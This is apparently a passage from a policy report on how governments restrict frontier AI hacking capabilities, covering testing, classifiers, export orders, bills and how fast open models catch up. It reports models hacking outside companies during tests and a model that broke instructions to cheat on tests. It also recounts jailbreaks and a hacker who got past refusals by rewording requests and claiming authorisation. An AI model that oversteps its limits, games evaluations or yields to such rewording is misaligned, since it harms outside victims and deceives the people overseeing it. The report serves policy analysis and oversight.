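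Other proposals concern who makes the decisions. Austin wants the system to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing, encourage competition and protect data from surveillance. The Stimson Center would rather spread the capability by supporting open models and spending more on defence. That would weaken any monopoly, but nobody could withdraw an open model that proved more dangerous than expected.

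## How governments have restricted frontier models

Governments have six main tools for limiting frontier models. From mildest to strictest, they are testing before release, safety classifiers, vetted access, export licensing, release licensing and the power to shut a model down. In 2026 the US government used or influenced the first four without any statute on frontier models. Bills before Congress would add the other two, and the EU can already order a model off the market under existing law.

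### Testing before release

US government testing of frontier models began in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

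The executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make this more systematic. President Trump had put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Under the order, officials build classified tests of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides whether a model has reached that level. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", so the general public could wait much longer. Officials can also help the developer choose those partners.

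Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. They can try to persuade the developer to wait, or another department can act under a different law.

Thirty days is short for a thorough test, given that AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range. But a much longer review would be hard to fit between model releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. It also reports that the review window had come down from 90 days. With a 90-day window, the government would often still have been testing one model when the next was ready.

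The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the details. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they sent a draft to the large developers in July. The administration was also considering a separate regulator modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police their own industry. In August the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not publish it. Semafor reports that developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and cites a Politico story that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products.

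Some secrecy is useful because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could use them to learn which abilities worry American officials most. Semafor suggests that officials may have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the main benefit to the government may be early notice of upcoming models. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat competing developers alike. The government could publish the threshold, the time limits and the grounds for requesting a delay, and keep only the questions secret, as examination boards do.

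It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill requiring pre-release approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this description is right, the United States already has something like release licensing, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

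The September accord adds tests by auditors the companies hire. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the task force as a coordinator of federal policy, so it is not a regulator.

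### Safety classifiers

Developers choose, build and run their own safety classifiers, though a government can press for stricter ones. A classifier applies to every user of the model and triggers on the content of a request or answer. The developer can adjust or remove it at any time, so it is one of the easiest restrictions to reverse.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

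The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a user only into the margin, so the model answers something it would normally refuse but that is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

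A wide margin blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest stops 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99 per cent but wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest, it stops 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones. That is about a thousand extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one. This could be worthwhile if one request might lead to an attack on a payment system, but not if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

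### Vetted access

A classifier often cannot distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal gang, because both may send the same prompts. Vetted access deals with this by checking who the user is. Developers started the first vetted-access programmes, but the US government has since become involved in choosing the users. In June it decided which American organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.

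The restriction applies to everyone not on the approved list, including people who would have used the model well. A developer can close an approved account within minutes, but cannot take back flaws or exploits the user has already found. A mistaken approval is therefore only partly reversible, unlike a mistaken refusal, which lasts only until someone corrects it.

Vetting also takes time and information. A developer can check an employer or a professional record over a few weeks, but it may have no way to check millions of existing customers overnight. The US government's export order in June depended on an overnight check of this kind.

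### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, barring access by all foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States. The order could cover people inside the country because American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

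The government acted because of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could produce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the underlying model's distinctive abilities.

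If that is right, the behaviour in Amazon's report added almost no risk, because an attacker could already have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it did not explain in its post how it prompted the weaker models. The prompts matter because a flaw is much easier to find once somebody has pointed to the right piece of code. But the government and Amazon took part in the review, and the government then lifted the controls, so it presumably did not think the finding was badly wrong.

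Officials did not have this finding on 12 June. They knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a three-day-old model, and that without them the model was among the best in the world at hacking. One successful jailbreak might have led to worse ones. It was reasonable to pause access briefly while experts checked, since the developer of a closed model can restore access later but cannot undo an attack.

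The jailbreak was a much weaker reason for a ban by nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for American criminals, who could still use the model under the order. State-backed hackers are often foreign, but they could have used a stolen or borrowed American account. The order also cut off foreigners with no interest in hacking, such as nurses and programmers. The government probably restricted access by nationality because export controls were the power it had available, and they apply to foreigners.

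The government removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Access for Glasswing's foreign partners was still under discussion with the government.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The department might have chosen differently if its own testers had reported their view of the old safeguards before it acted.

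The classifier may also have done less for security than the 99 per cent figure suggests. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the behaviour that alarmed the government, the fix may mainly have changed which model answered, although Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests.

Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an order disclaiming any licensing power. The controls did not legally contradict it, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own testing framework and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers. But a developer could agree to every voluntary test and still have its product suddenly restricted. No published capability threshold triggered the controls. They are also hard to challenge quickly, because the 2018 statute behind most American export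 controls exempts them from the usual court review of agency decisions.

The episode is encouraging for supporters of restriction because it showed that a government could withdraw a closed frontier model within a day and restore it within three weeks. But it gives little support to the claim that restriction kept a dangerous capability from attackers, since that capability was already public. It better supports the case for fast, competent testing and for a power that officials can use against a specific danger.

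### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the government had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency. Anthropic afterwards began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works for.
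3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

The June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is sound. It would probably score low on breadth too, because Anthropic says it gave access to one kind of behaviour. An official with these scores on 12 June would have had good reason to ask for a fix and leave the model online.

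The first criterion is a version of marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score can fall because other models improve, even if nobody fixes it. This is sensible for deciding what to do today, but it could mislead if every developer called its own jailbreak minor because a competitor's model was equally easy to misuse.

The scale does not fully measure systemic cyber risk, because breadth counts the tasks a jailbreak unlocks but not the organisations an attacker could then harm at once. A jailbreak that unlocked only one task would score low on breadth even if that task was exploiting a program that a thousand banks use. Officials would need to account for this, perhaps with a fifth criterion for how many organisations share the likely targets.

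Anthropic said it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, it would start putting protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then much of the harm would have happened. The June proposal also doesn't specify what score should lead a government to act or who should do the scoring. A developer has a reason to score jailbreaks of its own model low, so a body like CAISI would be a better judge.

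### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows developers to release models without prior permission, but it puts duties on them and lets the European Commission intervene if those duties are not enough. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, on grounds such as its abilities or its number of users. The developer of a model in this class must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it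 against theft. These duties cover both open-weight and closed models, and apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

If the Commission has serious concerns, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would achieve little against an open-weight model. The Commission can reverse a withdrawal. Before imposing any of these measures, it can hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises instead. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026.

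The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. Financial regulators use the term differently. The Act's definition describes a property of a model, whereas systemic cyber risk depends on how organisations are connected and whether they can fail together.

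Systemic risk under the EU AI Act overlaps with systemic cyber risk, but an official who says that a model poses "systemic risk" under the Act is not necessarily saying that it could bring down a payment system. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists large-scale cyber attacks among four systemic risks that developers should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore fall under the Act because it is good at manipulating people, even if it were useless for hacking. Conversely, a small model in a good harness could help with a serious attack while staying far below the Act's training threshold, and the CrowdStrike outage was systemic for a few days without involving a frontier model.

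A developer can calculate whether a model will cross the computing threshold before the model exists, whereas hacking ability has to be tested. But the threshold treats two models alike if they took the same amount of computing, even if one is far better at hacking. The American order of 2 June uses hacking ability as its trigger, which fits the danger better, but the NSA keeps the test secret and developers can ignore the result.

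### Release licensing and shutdown powers

Release licensing bars a developer from releasing a covered model until an official approves it. A shutdown power lets an official stop a model that people are already using. Five bills in Congress propose one or both of these, or something similar.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest of the five bills to a pure licensing system. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies more on disclosure and outside review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced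 the July version with her.

The American AI Security Act would make NSA reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models already in use.

| Bill | Trigger | Authority | Deadline | Status on 4 December 2026 | Source |
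|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent testers | No release until approval | In the Senate since 3 December | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |
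| FRONTIER (revised) | Development of a frontier model | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent testers and power to block dangerous models | Continuing duties to disclose and report | Revised without its Republican co-author | Hashim and colleagues |
| American AI Security | First release, or release after a substantial change | NSA reviews under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | In two House committees since November | MeriTalk |
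| AI Kill Switch | A serious incident involving a large commercial system | Department of Homeland Security | Company reports within 15 days; rules due 90 days after enactment | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July | Broadband Breakfast |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government is slow. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but may release the model anyway if the government misses its deadline. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the developer can't release the model until the government approves it. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under the Act and hold up harmless ones under licensing. Because capable evaluators are scarce, whichever system Congress chose, the corresponding failure would be fairly likely.

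Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act too, because most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. The emergency power would cover part of that gap. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a higher bar than the Commerce Department applied in June, when a single jailbreak report was enough.

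Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, although its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. According to Lau and colleagues' July roundup, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had also hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. SAFE would do more about such cases because it covers internal use and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders.

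The Kill Switch Act also applies only if the computing used to train a system cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each new model separately, it would exclude a model in its first weeks, when nobody yet knows how people will misuse it. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. Congress could fix this by counting the developer's total revenue from AI.

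Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In the earlier example, where a release was worth $1 billion to the developer, the larger fine would take 50 days to cancel the gain. A company would have other reasons to obey, including its government contracts and its reputation, but the fine alone might not stop a determined one.

Shutting down a widely used model could cause a systemic event. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, an order to switch it off would disrupt them all at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. The suspension in June caused no such failure, perhaps partly because Fable 5 was only three days old. Before suspending a two-year-old model, officials would need to know which services depended on it and whether they could switch to another. The Kill Switch Act includes the power to order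 a slowdown, which would help because officials could block hacking requests and leave the rest of the service running.

None of the five bills was close to becoming law in early December. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

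The next Congress will be more favourable to regulation, with Democrats holding at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. Until Congress passes a bill he will sign or overrides his veto, the US government's strongest tool for withdrawing a frontier model will probably remain the export law it used in June.

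## How long a restriction keeps a capability out of attackers' hands

Premise 4 is that few organisations have the capability, so a restriction can keep it from attackers for a useful time. How long depends mainly on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed frontier model and appearing in models that anyone can obtain. Most estimates of this lag for hacking skill in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

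A restriction can delay attackers for less time than that. They may gain access to the restricted model itself or use a closed rival with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed skills comparable to Mythos Preview's within weeks. The delay could also be longer if limited access makes the model harder to copy.

### Matching open models to closed ones

AISI gives an open-weight model the same tests as a series of closed ones, finds the closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between the two release dates. For its July 2026 estimate, it used 70 short tasks, each testing a narrow skill, and allowed five attempts per task. It also ran the models on its cyber ranges.

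GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Using its own tests, the American testing centre CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as skilled at hacking as Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

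The estimate is for the best open model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, lagged by five months on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new.

The open models were also cheaper. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's low price is most useful for attacks it can already carry out, since an attacker gains little by repeating a run that always stalls at the same step.

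The difference in skill that a lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on hacking tasks, and that the length of the tasks models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could. If progress at the frontier sped up and the lag stayed the same, the difference in skill would grow.

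AISI's method has two limits that matter for policy. It counts from release dates, but developers have models for some time before releasing them, so open models are further behind developers' private models than the method shows. It also measures only past progress. GLM-5.2 showed how long open models took to reach the level of February 2026, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

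### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The first test of whether open models could repeat that jump came within weeks, when Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average.

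The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3's lag depends on which of these results one uses. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, so Kimi K3 was little more than three months behind if one full completion is enough. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was close to Opus 4.6's 16, which makes the lag five months. It had not yet caught up on browser exploits, so its lag there was still unknown.

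An attacker might care most about the single completion. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can retry freely has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven runs. Retrying is harder on a real network, where failed attempts may alert the defenders. It also doesn't help with a task the model cannot do, as Kimi K3's score of zero on the browser flaws suggests.

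Open models passed that barrier within about six weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access, much as Anthropic had done in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic then tested the open model, GLM-5.3, against its own Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In another session, researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model combined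 two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants rules for open models, so it has a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. But Z.ai itself had warned about the model's skill, and CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

There are better reasons to doubt that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in tests by Irregular. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so memory could have helped there too, though it cannot explain the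 discovery of unknown flaws.

The US standards institute estimates GLM-5.3's lag at around four months, according to the Straits Times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from hacking tests.

| Open model and test | Closed model it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
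| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, CAISI's hacking tests | Leading US models of the time | About 4 months | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 5 months | Kumari |

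The estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ by only two or three months, but that is enough to change whether open models had made the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Four months before late August is late April, after the jump, while six or seven months before is late January or February, before it. The answer seems to vary by task, since GLM-5.3 had caught up on browser exploits but probably not on long attacks.

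By early December, nobody had reported an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one that matches it would arrive between January and April 2027.

### How a capability spreads

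Other developers can build the capability themselves, and restricting who may use a model does little to slow them. Announcing the model also shows them that the capability is achievable. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This kind of training requires software to attack and a way to check whether the attack worked, but no access to a rival's model. Hacking skill also comes with general coding skill, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, so a developer trying only to improve a programming assistant might also produce a model that is better at hacking.

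Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. A restriction should slow this route, because a developer cannot train on answers it cannot get. Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why it trailed so far on exploits. This could be because the closed models' safeguards block answers about exploits but allow ordinary coding answers.

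If attackers stole the model's weights, they would have the capability immediately. Limits on customer access do not protect the weights, which sit on the developer's own computers, and they make a stolen copy more valuable. The developer has to prevent theft through its own security.

Attackers may instead get unauthorised access to the model without stealing its weights. Just Security reports that at least one group reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Vetted access reduces this risk by keeping the number of users small, but each approved organisation brings its own staff and suppliers. If, to use an invented figure, each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a login each month, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and about 70 per cent with 120. The developer can at least cancel a stolen login once it notices.

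Finally, a better harness can get more out of a weaker model, and restricting frontier models does not affect this. The Israeli security firm A Security put seven models into its own four-agent attack system and had them look for planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, the best result, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the cheapest closed model cost $9.54. But the system gave every model the same 100 leads, which removes much of the difficulty, and none of the closed models came from Anthropic. The result shows that a cheap open model is good enough for some work once a harness has organised it. It provides little evidence about an attack like the one on Zero Energy, where the model had to work out its own approach.

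Mythos Preview allows a rough check on whether restricting a model lengthens the lag. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 openly, and an open model matched it on short tasks after four months. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and an open model matched it on ExploitBench after a little under five months. That difference is too small to mean much, since the tests were not the same. This is also only one case, and it is confounded because Chinese developers could learn from GPT-5.5 and later from Claude Fable 5 in the meantime. Restricting one model while similar ones are on sale probably can't show how well restricting all of them would work.

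### The claim that restriction is moot

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models is "an unwinnable battle", mainly because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. One hacker, whose working files researchers later found, used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker's prompts were vague, and the models supplied most of the technical work. Uren thinks that Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own computer, could now do the same.

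The models' safeguards did little to stop the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted that the work was authorised. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent, and that governments should prepare for everyone having a Mythos-level model.

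Riegler and colleagues still consider restriction necessary, but they also argue that an attacker who loses one model can put another into the same harness and keep most of the work. AgentFlow, for example, ran on an open-weight model that no access rule could have taken away. In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University call access controls a temporary solution at best and investment in defence the only long-term one.

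This is a strong argument against relying on restriction for years, but a weaker one for the claim that restriction achieves nothing now. Uren concedes that in June nobody could simply ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. Ji and Lohn mention early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 might equal the latest American models at hacking, but CAISI soon found it significantly weaker than the strongest of them.

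The case of the 14 companies is also stronger evidence against safeguards than against vetted access. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were on general sale, so the hacker only had to claim to be authorised, whereas a vetting programme would have required evidence. The break-ins harmed the victims, but they were a series of separate losses. If a restriction is meant to prevent systemic events, it matters most who can get the skills those events require, and the existence of open models that are good at routine break-ins does not show who can.

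Uren's desktop example also needs qualifying, because Kimi K3 requires far more memory than a normal desktop computer has. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Attackers can rent hardware with enough memory, but the company renting it out may notice them, and renting is an extra step for someone with few skills. Smaller models will probably remove this obstacle as they improve.

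### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that the cost of reproducing a given AI capability falls too fast for anyone to contain it for good. But some time passes between when a frontier model first reaches a capability and when that capability becomes widely available. Toner called this interval an "adaptation buffer" and urged society to use it to prepare. AISI calls it "preparation time".

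On this view, a restriction can be worthwhile even though it will eventually fail, if defenders use the time before then. Each new frontier model also starts a new buffer period, so defenders could stay several months ahead of attackers indefinitely, as long as the lag lasts and developers keep giving defenders access first.

Some defenders get less of the buffer than others. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. An organisation that waited for Claude Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, had 80 days, and the model was unavailable for 19 of them because of the June export order. If a developer reached a capability in secret, defenders would lose part of the buffer without knowing it had begun.

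The lag matters most for less skilled attackers. A state-backed team can find unknown flaws without a frontier model, and may be able to train or steal one. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that withholding model weights from open release makes attacks harder for lower-tier attackers but does very little against those with the resources to train their own models. Restriction is still useful, because a lack of skill has generally held back terrorists and political activists.

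Unskilled attackers may not have to wait much longer than skilled ones. When a strong open model appears, skilled hackers can build a harness around it and sell or publish the result, and the NCSC has already seen attackers combine free hacking software with cheap open models. An unskilled attacker therefore has to wait for the diffusion lag plus the time someone else needs to package the model. Nobody seems to have measured that packaging time, and it could be only weeks.

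The lag may also widen again. In November 2026, several Chinese developers began to restrict hacking capabilities themselves. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

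If this restraint lasts, attackers will have only GLM-5.3 and older models while closed models keep improving, and the lag will grow by a month every month. But the restraint could end if a single developer abandons it, and users may be able to train some of the missing skill back into an open model. The restraint also doesn't affect models already in circulation. Ding and Anderson cite CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

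Open models' lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI first estimated the average lag on its overall index at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. That change is too small to be strong evidence that the lag is growing.

### Restricting open weights

Since open-weight models end the buffer, some people want to restrict them as well. In July 2026 Anthropic published its position on this, written by Dario Amodei. According to Mishcon de Reya, the company asked for three measures short of a ban: tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers.

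The main argument for treating open weights more strictly is that a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of proving dangerous, and that a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage a month while attackers can use it. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after one month, the expected damage is $100 million. If the model is open and defences take a year to catch up, the expected damage is $1.2 billion, because attackers can use it for twelve times as long.

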